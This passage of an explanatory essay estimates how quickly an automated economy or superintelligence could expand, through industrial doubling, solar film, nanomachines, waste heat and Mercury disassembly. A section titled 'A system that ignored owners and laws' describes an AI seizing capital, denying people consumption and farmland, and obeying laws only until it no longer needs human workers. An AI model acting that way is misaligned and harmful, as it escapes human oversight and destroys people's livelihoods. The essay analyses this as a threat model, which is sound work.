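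Metals are also a small problem at first. Miners now dig copper ore with about 0.5 per cent copper, compared with 2 per cent in 1900, and further growth would push them to poorer ores. But mining is a small part of the economy, and Binder estimates that scarcer metals would take only about 0.02 off the yearly growth rate over the first several doublings. Oil is a bigger problem, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that ran entirely on solar power and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79, before allowing for delays.

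Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. If industry could double in ten months, materials in a factory that took two years to build would sit unused through more than two doublings. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

Consumption makes the largest difference. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people divide output between consuming it now and investing it for later. The result depends on how patient people are, so it is an illustration, not a forecast.

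Other countries' tables give similar results. With free labour and today's working hours, the rates for 16 industrial countries run from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States is at 0.54, which is also the average. The answer is therefore unlikely to depend on some oddity of American industry.

### Getting started

The American economy has the wrong mix of output for growing this fast. It makes a lot of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent.

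Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the economy could change over without people's consumption falling below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from so little. Electricity is the slowest to grow of the important industries, since power stations need a lot of capital and already make up a large part of the economy. If the economy reinvests half its output and new plants take six months to come into use, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

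Part 2 also includes a simpler model, in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13 per cent, roughly what the United States now invests in buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. An agent that controlled a few large companies would therefore be only several years behind one that directed all the country's investment.

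Some readers of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the LessWrong version of Part 1, expected computer chips to delay this expansion. Binder replied that chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, and that building more plants can make up for long waits. One reader doubted that extra money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly. Binder admitted not having looked at chips in detail, so this objection is unresolved.

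### Older and cheaper methods

A robot economy would have little reason to keep today's production methods, which suit a world where labour is expensive and borrowing is cheap. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for faster methods that already exist or once existed. The central estimate is that such an economy would double every four to eight months, a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 a year.

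The most certain saving comes from leaving out what only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Another comes from running average plants more like the best ones. Factories could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. When the economy's output doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years does nearly all its work after the economy has grown so large that one old machine's output hardly matters.

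Older production methods would also help automated industry grow faster. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, so it now needs more capital for each unit of output, and its von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. If robot workers are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty of them and little machinery can be a better investment than a modern mill with five and a lot of machinery.

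These estimates are less well supported than those in Part 1. Binder had the AI model Claude judge how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be, without measurements to support the figures, and did not recalculate the effects of using up ores and fuels. The growth rate of 0.88, which comes from removing only what exists for human workers, is better supported.

Delays also prevent better machines from speeding up growth in proportion. Suppose each unit of capital produces a new units a year, but each takes T years to come into use. The capital arriving today was ordered by the smaller economy of T years ago, so the growth rate g satisfies

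g = a × e^(−gT)

With a delay of six months and a equal to 1, the growth rate is 0.70. If machines became ten times as productive, it would rise to 2.65, less than four times as high. At that point, shortening the delay would increase the growth rate more than making the machines still more productive.

### Human hands first, then robots

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect automated industry to begin with AI directing human workers, perhaps through phones that let it see and hear what each worker is doing. They guess that better-instructed workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again, which they round to a tenfold gain. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

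In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. A later stage would use nanotechnology, machines that build on a very small scale. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots would double with today's physical technology.

The first estimate starts from American manufacturing, which adds about $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment. That suggests a doubling time of about two years, which better management by AI might cut to a year or less. The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did the work of six people earning $40,000 each would do so in five months. But a rapidly growing industry would also have to build new factories, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. After allowing for that expense and for free planning by AI, the second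 estimate is also about a year.

This agrees with Binder's result, but the support isn't fully independent, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. They are also less confident than a single number implies. One passage in their appendix puts the doubling time at "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently.

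Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to lag behind software because physical jobs are more varied than computer work and collecting data on them is expensive. Robots may also take one to four years to become twice as efficient, while AI algorithms take a year or less. The biggest difference is that a company can run millions of copies of a good AI model soon after training it, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

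A superintelligence that has just become free to act would also have this problem. It might have the world's best engineering plans but almost no machines to carry them out, so it would have a strong reason to hire people.

### From rates to a date

The world uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. That is 333 times as much, so reaching it would take 8.4 doublings.

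This takes about 10 years at 1.2 years per doubling, and about 18 years at 2.2. Halfway through that period, industry would be using only about 5 per cent of its final power.

The 10-year figure is probably too short for present methods. It assumes that industry already has the right mix. In Part 2, with everything above today's consumption reinvested and a six-month delay, the first two doublings take 6 years, which raises the total to about 14. The 10-year figure also uses a growth rate for an economy that still burns fossil fuels, though the endpoint is a planet covered in solar panels. At the all-solar rate of 0.45 a year, 8.4 doublings take about 13 years even without delays or a change of mix. That rate allows for only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees isn't enough.

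Better methods would bring the date forward. If industry doubled every four to eight months, 8.4 doublings would take three to six years. Growth could also speed up as experience makes production cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three six months each and the rest three months each, all 8.4 would take about five years.

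A reasonable estimate of the wait is therefore one or two decades for a system that uses today's methods, and less than one decade for a system that improves on them. Both estimates assume that the system starts with control of the world's industry and that nobody fights back.

### Why most economists expect less

Few economists expect growth this fast. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to imagine that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, with robots able to help in any home or factory. In that case, the median economist forecast GDP growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. At that rate the economy doubles about every 20 years, so 8.4 doublings would take about 170 years.

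Binder argues that people who forecast slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. This seems true of the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he expects AI to raise overall productivity by less than 0.53 per cent over ten years, because many tasks that depend on context are hard for AI to learn.

This criticism is less fair to the economists in the survey, who were asked about very capable robots. But the question didn't specify how widely people would use AI, and it left some tasks to humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists the economists' reasons, which include slow adoption, the years it takes to build power plants, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed country. Slow adoption is the strongest of these, since Binder's model already includes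 building times and the lack of precedent matters less when past economies couldn't manufacture workers. The economists were also unsure, with a typical range of 1 to 7 per cent.

Another objection is that a few tasks that resist automation, which economists call weak links, may hold back all the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports a result by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. The paper argues that the last weak link will be people checking the machines' work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

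Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a good reply for the first few years, but 20-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings, about half the number needed to cover the land. Production could grow enough to cover the land without further automation only if people had to do no more than about one task in 333.

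*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers whether some physical task might never be automated. In its model, if computing power grows without limit, human labour is certain to remain necessary only if some essential physical task would take infinite computing power to automate. That is hard to believe of any task that a human body already does on the energy from a few meals a day. A task that took a very large but finite amount of computing power to automate could still delay growth for years.

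Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that growth is also limited by demand for the output. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving unused capacity like China's empty cities. Time limits how much people can consume, since even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day to drive.

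A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff* answered Hammond's objection by comparing people to native animals on a planet where someone else is building automated factories. The factories can keep doubling whether or not the animals want what they make. The objection is strong for an economy that exists to serve consumers, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which has a use for everything its factories can make.

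Hammond also points out that models of explosive growth are fragile, because growth eventually slows if doubling capital yields slightly less than double the output. Binder's equation assumes that output does double. This is plausible while land, ore and energy are plentiful, since a second identical factory should produce as much as the first. It becomes less plausible as industry fills the planet.

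Laws could also slow the process, though Binder expects some country to allow the robots. Binder thinks slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But measured from the point when a superintelligence is already free to act, a five-year delay would lengthen a ten-year process by half.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That description is fair, because a von Neumann growth rate is a maximum, and whether an economy approaches it depends on the goals of the people or machines in charge.

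### A system that ignored owners and laws

All these models describe an economy in which people own the factories and obey laws. A superintelligence that ignored property and law would escape some of the limits on growth. It wouldn't need customers, building permits or people to check its work, and it wouldn't have to persuade thousands of firms to adopt new methods once it controlled them. It could also burn coal, which Binder rules out as a long-term energy source because of climate damage rather than scarcity.

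A system could keep everyone at their present standard of living for several years and grow almost as fast as one that gave people nothing. The table compares a system that gives people nothing with one that lets their consumption grow as fast as the economy. Giving them nothing raises the growth rate from 0.32 to 0.59, which shortens 8.4 doublings from 18 years to 10. The difference is much smaller if consumption is frozen at today's level. In one version of Part 2 that does this and assumes no delays, the share of output available for investment approaches 90 per cent by the fourth year. The serious conflict would come later, when the system's factories and solar panels needed the farmland.

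Seizing buildings and machines might not help much either. Part 2 tests the effect of letting the economy tear down existing capital and reuse the parts. Even recovering an unrealistically large share of the capital's value would speed up the growth of electricity output by a few months at most. One reason is that the model protects the factories that supply people's present needs, which a ruthless system would not do. The other is that much of the existing capital is housing, which is of little use for making machine tools, and this would limit a ruthless system too.

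The physical limits would be the same for any owner. Concrete has to harden, chips take about three months to pass through an advanced factory, and someone has to build the machine tools before anyone can use them. If a system broke the law, suppliers might also refuse to deliver, workers might walk out, and armies might bomb its power lines. These setbacks would slow its growth most early on, while it still depended on human workers. A patient system might therefore pay its bills and obey the law for the first few doublings, until its own machines could do without people.

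## What sets the fastest possible rate on Earth?

A superintelligence could invent new production methods, but the laws of physics would still limit it. Energy takes longer to reproduce itself than any other industry in Binder's tables, so Part 4 of Binder's series works out how fast an energy supply could grow with much better technology.

### Energy payback

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to yield the energy that building it took. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output goes into making more panels, the number of panels can grow by at most a tenth a day. In general, if T is the payback time, the growth rate g obeys

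g ≤ 1/T

With a payback time of ten days, the panels can't double in less than about seven.

An economy could outgrow its energy supply for a while by using energy more efficiently, but not by much. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows.

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder calculates that an electricity industry based on such panels would take 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to build a second one. By the same measure, steel mills take about 19 days to produce the steel for a second set of mills, and machine tool makers take about four weeks to produce the machine tools for a second set of factories.

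### A panel like plastic film

Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. If industry doubled every few weeks, a panel that lasted one year would be good enough. Binder's design is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would roll out like the sheeting that farmers staple to their fields. The film contains two even thinner layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light. In a sunny place, a square metre would deliver an average of 40 watts. Making it would take about 4 megajoules, which it would generate in 28 hours.

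The panels also need wiring, batteries for the night and power lines. With batteries and 1,000 km of transmission, the whole system would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it. Almost two thirds of that energy goes into the cables, converters and power lines. The time would fall to about four days if factories stood next to the panels, and rise to 28 days with 3,000 km of transmission.

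Someone also has to build the factories that make all this. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for about 16 days before its output embodies as much energy as the cell itself. That hardly matters in today's economy, where a smelter runs for decades. In an industry that doubles every 16 days, though, the average machine is only 23 days old, so most factories have not had long to repay the energy used to build them. Faster growth makes the machines younger still, and Binder's figures lead to

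1/g = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. The left side is the longest payback time that allows growth at rate g. On the right, 10.4 days is the payback time without factories, and 154g is the time that the factories add. Solving for g gives about 0.054 a day.

Delays slow growth a little more. Refining copper takes about a week, a new smelter has to warm up slowly so that its lining doesn't crack, and solar panels installed at sunset produce no power until morning.

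| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panels, batteries and power lines | 7 days |
| The factories that make them as well | 13 days |
| Delays in supply and construction as well | 16 days |

Going from the world's present power use to the power that solar panels on all its land would supply takes 8.4 doublings. At 16 days per doubling, that would take 134 days, or about four and a half months. With factories as heavy as today's, Binder gets a doubling time of 32 days, not counting delays, which would stretch the total to about nine months.

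Both totals assume that the new system already supplies as much power as the world uses now. Starting at a thousandth of that size would add 160 days at the faster rate. Developing the system would also take time. Nobody makes this kind of panel on a large scale, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder also relied on Claude to help design the system and estimate how long each kind of factory would take to build. The result is therefore better evidence that doubling in weeks is physically possible than that 16 days is the right number.

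The calculation covers only the energy supply. Binder expects mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. For example, if a chip takes three months to pass through a factory and industry doubles every 16 days, the chips finished today were started when industry was about fifty times smaller. Chip factories would have to start about fifty times as many chips as industry needed at the time, or industry would have to manage with simpler chips that take less time to make.

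### Running short of metals

The panels would use up some elements long before they covered the land. Binder compares the amount of each element in the design with the world's reserves, meaning the deposits that companies could profitably mine today. Reserves of iodine and caesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run out before the system reached 100 terawatts, and tin reserves would run out before 1,000 terawatts. Seawater contains much more iodine than the reserves do, and other panel designs might do without caesium.

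Copper becomes a problem later. The figures in Part 4 suggest that known deposits, including those not worth mining today, would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels covered less than a third of the land. Covering all the land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, and those deposits hold about 1.5 billion. Binder, however, writes that copper would begin to run short only once panels covered most of the land.

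None of these shortages has to stop growth, because a system could redesign the panels, replace much of the copper with aluminium, or mine lower-grade ore. But each remedy takes time or energy. At two weeks per doubling, a system that reached 100 terawatts would have about two months to solve the copper problem.

### Smaller machines

Some living things already reproduce much faster than Binder's panels could. The fastest-growing algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, using sunlight and simple chemicals. But they can't generate electricity or send power across a continent, so an industry could not run on anything quite like them.

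Being small helps machines multiply quickly, as it does algae. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many movements per second because each movement is a millionth as far. A small machine also has more surface for its weight, which helps it take in materials. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar, in the Forethought study of robot growth, make nanotechnology the last stage of an industrial explosion. They estimate its top speed from animals rather than bacteria, because machines that rebuild a whole economy would need to follow complicated instructions, and bacteria may be too simple for that. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

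The comparison is loose because flies and rats eat food that other organisms made, while a self-replicating industry has to start from rock, air and sunlight. Binder's approach is more informative because it starts from materials and energy. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it long distances would need similar batteries and cables to larger ones, so they would still take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days. At five days per doubling, 8.4 doublings would take six weeks.

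Researchers disagree about whether anyone could build such machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed "assemblers", devices that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that they were impossible. Baum (2003) introduced the two men's letters to each other in *Nanotechnology*, an article in a chemistry magazine.

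Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. He said the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a machine only has to bring the right molecules together. The machine would be a small factory with conveyors and computers, rather than a swarm of roaming robots.

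Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. To get the right one, an assembler would need something like an enzyme, the kind of molecule that guides reactions in living cells. Known enzymes work in water, and living things can't make steel or silicon crystals. Without enzymes, Smalley thought, the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list". Drexler thought that precise positioning could do much of what an enzyme does, and pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes.

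The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine about technology and society, concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That is a fair description of Smalley's argument about fingers, which didn't apply to what Drexler had proposed. But Smalley's later point puts the burden of proof on Drexler, because the lack of proof that something is impossible doesn't show that it works. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves in water, but a dry version that can build nearly anything is still a proposal. A superintelligence would have to find out by experiment which reactions were reliable.

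### Heat from fast growth

Tiny machines that turned all living matter into copies of themselves would give off heat, even if they worked perfectly. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how this heat would limit them. Freitas estimated that a simple machine might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If copying speed were the only limit, its descendants could convert all living matter in about two hours.

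Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. The last doubling would then release about 5 × 10²³ joules. A planet 4 degrees warmer radiates roughly 10,000 terawatts more into space, so getting rid of that much heat would take about 20 months. If the planet warmed to the boiling point of water, the last doubling could take as little as 12 days. The copying speed of a single machine makes little difference by then, because heat limits the speed of the last few doublings, which produce nearly all of the machines.

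The fastest possible rate depends on how much heat the process releases. Freitas cited an estimate by Drexler that nearly reversible methods might release a thousandth as much, but knew of no design that could achieve this. Plants, after billions of years of evolution, take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Peter McCluskey objected that the calculation assumes complete conversion. A process that converted only part of the material would release less heat, so it could do serious damage much sooner. This is a good objection to treating the 20 months as a guarantee of safety, but any process that releases a given amount of heat still has to spread it over time or let the temperature rise.

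### How hot could the Earth run?

The same relationship limits industry of any kind, because nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. If something on the surface released P terawatts of new heat, the planet would warm until it radiated that as well. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the new surface temperature would be roughly

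288 × (1 + P/120,000)^(1/4) kelvin

where 288 kelvin, or 15°C, is the average today. The formula assumes that the atmosphere goes on trapping the same share of heat.

| Doublings above present power use | New heat (terawatts) | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 580 | 0.3°C |
| 8.4 | 6,000 | 3.5°C |
| 10 | 18,000 | 10°C |
| 12 | 74,000 | 37°C |

Releasing about 20,000 terawatts of new heat, roughly ten doublings above present energy use, would warm the Earth by about 10 degrees. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, so the real warming would be greater.

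A small mass of machinery could produce this much heat if each kilogram used enough power. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) used the planet's energy balance to derive a limit on the total mass of active nanomachines. If each kilogram of them used 10 kilowatts, 2 billion tonnes, about the mass of steel the world makes in a year, would release 20,000 terawatts.

The source of the energy strongly affects how much the planet warms. Fusion releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat. If fusion plants turned 40 per cent of their heat into electricity, supplying 6,000 terawatts of electricity would release 15,000 terawatts of heat and warm the planet by almost 9 degrees. Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.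 About 30,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the land. If the land reflected 20 per cent of it and panels reflected 10 per cent, covering all the land would add about 3,000 terawatts of heat and warm the planet by almost 2 degrees. Panels would add more heat on pale desert sand and very little in a dark forest. Power beamed down from collectors in space would add heat just as fusion does.

People would therefore lose their farmland to a solar-powered system well before waste heat became their main problem. A fusion-powered system could make farmland too hot for crops without occupying any of it.

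The oceans would delay the warming. By Freitas's figures, warming all the world's seawater by 10 degrees takes about 6 × 10²⁵ joules, which is 95 years of heat at 20,000 terawatts. Air, land and the top layer of the sea would warm much sooner. But a system that needed only a few months of very high power could exceed the long-run limit, especially if it pumped its waste heat into deep water.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) studies planets whose energy use keeps growing exponentially, and considers both the damage that rising temperatures do to living things and the eventual loss of liquid water. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets its limit at the boiling point of water, 100°C. People and crops would die long before the Earth got that hot. By the formula above, reaching 100°C would take about 220,000 terawatts of new heat, between three and four doublings beyond the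 level that warms the Earth by 10 degrees.

A system with no interest in living things could let the Earth get hotter and use more power, because hot surfaces shed heat much faster than cool ones. It would still have reasons to limit the temperature, since heat makes solar cells less efficient and small machines less reliable. Freitas gives the example of a tiny force sensor that makes an error 0.2 per cent of the time at 300 kelvin and 3 per cent at 500. Even at 500 kelvin, or 227°C, the Earth could shed only about a million terawatts of new heat, less than 16 doublings above what people use today. A system that wanted more power would have to use it away from Earth.

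## How long would it take beyond Earth, and why do we see no sign of it?

Mercury is a common choice for the first large industry in space because it is rich in metal, has weak gravity and almost no air, and gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how long it would take to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm and then use the swarm's power to launch probes at every galaxy within reach. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows, whether or not anyone can build it yet. They assumed that people or their machines will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task.

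### Taking Mercury apart

The process begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and electric launchers that throw material into space, where half of it becomes solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the next load goes up faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a third of the sunlight falling on the collectors reaches Mercury as useful power. A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing rock or is lost. Each load takes five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years, and most of the material leaves in the last four.

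The five-year wait accounts for nearly all of that time. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, or 90 including processing and losses. The half-kilogram of collector made from it delivers nearly 400 watts, so it generates that much energy in about three days. The delayed-growth formula used for industry on Earth then gives a growth rate of about 1 a year, or a doubling every eight months. If the wait were one year, the swarm would double every ten weeks and the whole job would take roughly ten years.

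Dimming sunlight alone would give people on Earth little warning. Before climate feedbacks, a swarm spread evenly around the Sun would cool the Earth by about 0.7°C if it caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light, and by about 7.5°C if it caught 10 per cent. Doubling every eight months, the swarm would go from catching 1 per cent of the light to all of it in less than five years.

### The heat problem

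In its last years, this plan sends an enormous amount of power to a small planet. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if Mercury received the Sun's whole output as heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, which is far hotter than the temperature at which the launchers would melt.

Suppose that for every joule that lifts material, another joule becomes heat on the surface. Lifting the whole planet against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, so the shortest possible time in seconds is

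time = 1.8 × 10³⁰ / (σAT⁴)

Here A is Mercury's surface area, 7.4 × 10¹³ square metres, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, and σ (sigma) is the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat.

| Surface temperature | What happens near it | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant known materials melt | 53 years |

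Even these times are too short. The planet's surface shrinks as the work goes on, which lengthens each of them by about two thirds. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. If all the rest became heat on the surface, the job would take nine times as long, though factories in orbit could release some of that heat elsewhere.

The objection rules out the 31-year figure for the whole planet, but it weakens the idea of a swarm much less. Once heat limits the launchers, the swarm grows by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling. At 2,000 K, the material launched in one year would still make collectors that supply about five billion times as much power as people use today.

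The swarm may not need the whole planet either. Armstrong and Sandberg allow enough material for iron mirrors half a millimetre thick, although they expect the real mirrors to be a much thinner film on a frame. If the collectors were light enough to need only 1 per cent of Mercury, lifting that material would take about 1.7 per cent of the energy needed to lift the whole planet. At 2,000 K, the time would fall from 850 years to about 14.

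Asteroids are easier to keep cool than planets as they are taken apart. The energy needed rises with the fifth power of a body's radius, but the heat it can shed rises only with the square, so the time needed rises with the cube. A body of Mercury's density with a tenth of its radius would take about ten months at 2,000 K. However, the whole asteroid belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass. If half of the belt were usable, it could cover a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit with iron foil less than 0.004 millimetres thick.

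Sandberg has since come to prefer this approach, with foil collectors so light that the pressure of sunlight could hold them up. They would need so little material that the largest asteroids could supply it, and Mercury would not have to be taken apart. Sandberg accepts that waste heat could slow mining that is too concentrated, and sees this as another reason to mine many asteroids at once. Sandberg thinks the harder problem is deciding how many of each kind of machine to build at each stage.

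Some critics made a stronger objection, that sending so much solar power to Mercury would break the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors alone can't make anything hotter than the Sun's surface. Sandberg replied that the plan first turns the sunlight into electricity or microwaves, losing some of the energy as heat. This answers the second-law objection but doesn't solve the problem of melting machinery.

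*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also considers some odder remedies. Machines could throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a passing satellite would catch it and carry off much of the heat. Light shining on one side of the planet could also spin it until its equator reached escape velocity. This would take about 11 years with the Sun's full output, so it wouldn't much help a system that is still building the swarm it needs to collect that output.

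A useful swarm therefore seems possible in a few decades, and thin collectors made from many small bodies would be the best way to build it. But nobody has built a factory in space that can copy itself, and the five-year build time is an assumption.

### Six hours of sunlight

With a complete swarm, launching probes to other galaxies would take surprisingly little energy. Each probe has to deliver a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build more machines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator has a mass of 30 grams. They compare it to an acorn, which can have a mass of one gram and still grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a detailed design that Freitas published in 1980.

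An electromagnetic gun or a similar launcher would accelerate the probe, so it would need fuel to stop but not to get going. To slow 30 grams from 80 per cent of the speed of light, a fusion rocket needs a starting mass of more than 13 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel.

| Rocket used to stop | Launch mass | Share of light speed | Farthest reach, in light-years | Galaxies in reach | Sunlight needed for all launches |
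|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title come from its calculation for fusion rockets. A 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of light speed carries about 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Sending two to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and the launcher loses half of that, so collecting enough energy for all the launches takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

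This figure depends heavily on the 30-gram replicator. With the 500-tonne version, the launches would need between 754 and 11,400 years of sunlight. An intermediate plan might launch a trillion 50-tonne probes, each mostly shielding, at 90 per cent of light speed in case most were lost. By the same method, that would take about three years of sunlight. Even 11,400 years would be short compared with a journey of billions of years.

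Dust is a more serious problem than energy. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and round this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the density of dust, so if there were ten times as many dangerous grains, it would be 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

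Space inside the Milky Way is also much dustier than the space between galaxies, so launching straight from the Sun may not work. The system might first need to build launch sites thousands of light-years away, which would take thousands of years.

### The galaxy and the reachable universe

The farthest stars in the Milky Way's disc are roughly 75,000 light-years from the Sun. A probe would reach them in about 150,000 years at half the speed of light, or 750,000 years at a tenth of it. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a system to send probes to nearly every star at almost the same time, so most of the total time would be travel. They cite an older estimate of 50 million to one billion years for slower ships.

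Direct launches would also weaken Hanson's argument that frontier colonists descend from those that moved fastest. This selection needs many generations of colonies, but direct launches could reach every star in two or three generations. The original system's goals would therefore have fewer chances to change.

Beyond our galaxy, the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far anything sent from here can travel, even at the speed of light. Distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for anything from here to catch up. This is why the distances in the table don't rise in proportion to speed. We can still see some galaxies that are already out of reach, because the light we see left them billions of years ago. The philosopher Toby Ord describes these limits in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021).

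The limit gives an agent only a weak reason to hurry. Each year of delay shortens the farthest distance it can reach by about one light-year. For probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, that puts about one galaxy out of reach each year, from a total of four billion. An agent with an open-ended goal would count this as a loss, but a delay of a thousand years would lose it about 0.00002 per cent of the total. Threats from rivals would be a much stronger reason to hurry.

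Most of those galaxies could never send anything back. If a probe travelled at nearly the speed of light to a galaxy more than halfway to the limit, even a radio message sent on arrival would never reach home. An agent that only valued what it could use at home would have no reason to go beyond about half the maximum distance, and the region within that distance is about an eighth of the reachable volume. It might stop much sooner, since the energy it sent home would weaken as the universe expanded. An agent that valued paperclips wherever they were would keep going, unless it discounted distant gains.

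### What astronomers have looked for

If a superintelligence can do all this, and civilisations often build one with that goal, some should have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies. Probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light could have come from 388 million. The puzzle of why no probes have been seen is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

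Astronomers can also look for expanding systems that haven't reached us. A Dyson swarm would block some of its star's light and give off the captured energy as heat. Collectors at about room temperature would radiate mostly in the infrared, at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, so the star would look too faint in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Dust has the same effect, which makes the search harder.

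Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, used images from NASA's WISE space telescope to look for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies. The only earlier published search of this kind had covered 163. Griffith's team found no galaxy in which machines could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into infrared heat. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared that the figure could be above 50 per cent, but all fifty are presumably natural galaxies where many stars are forming.

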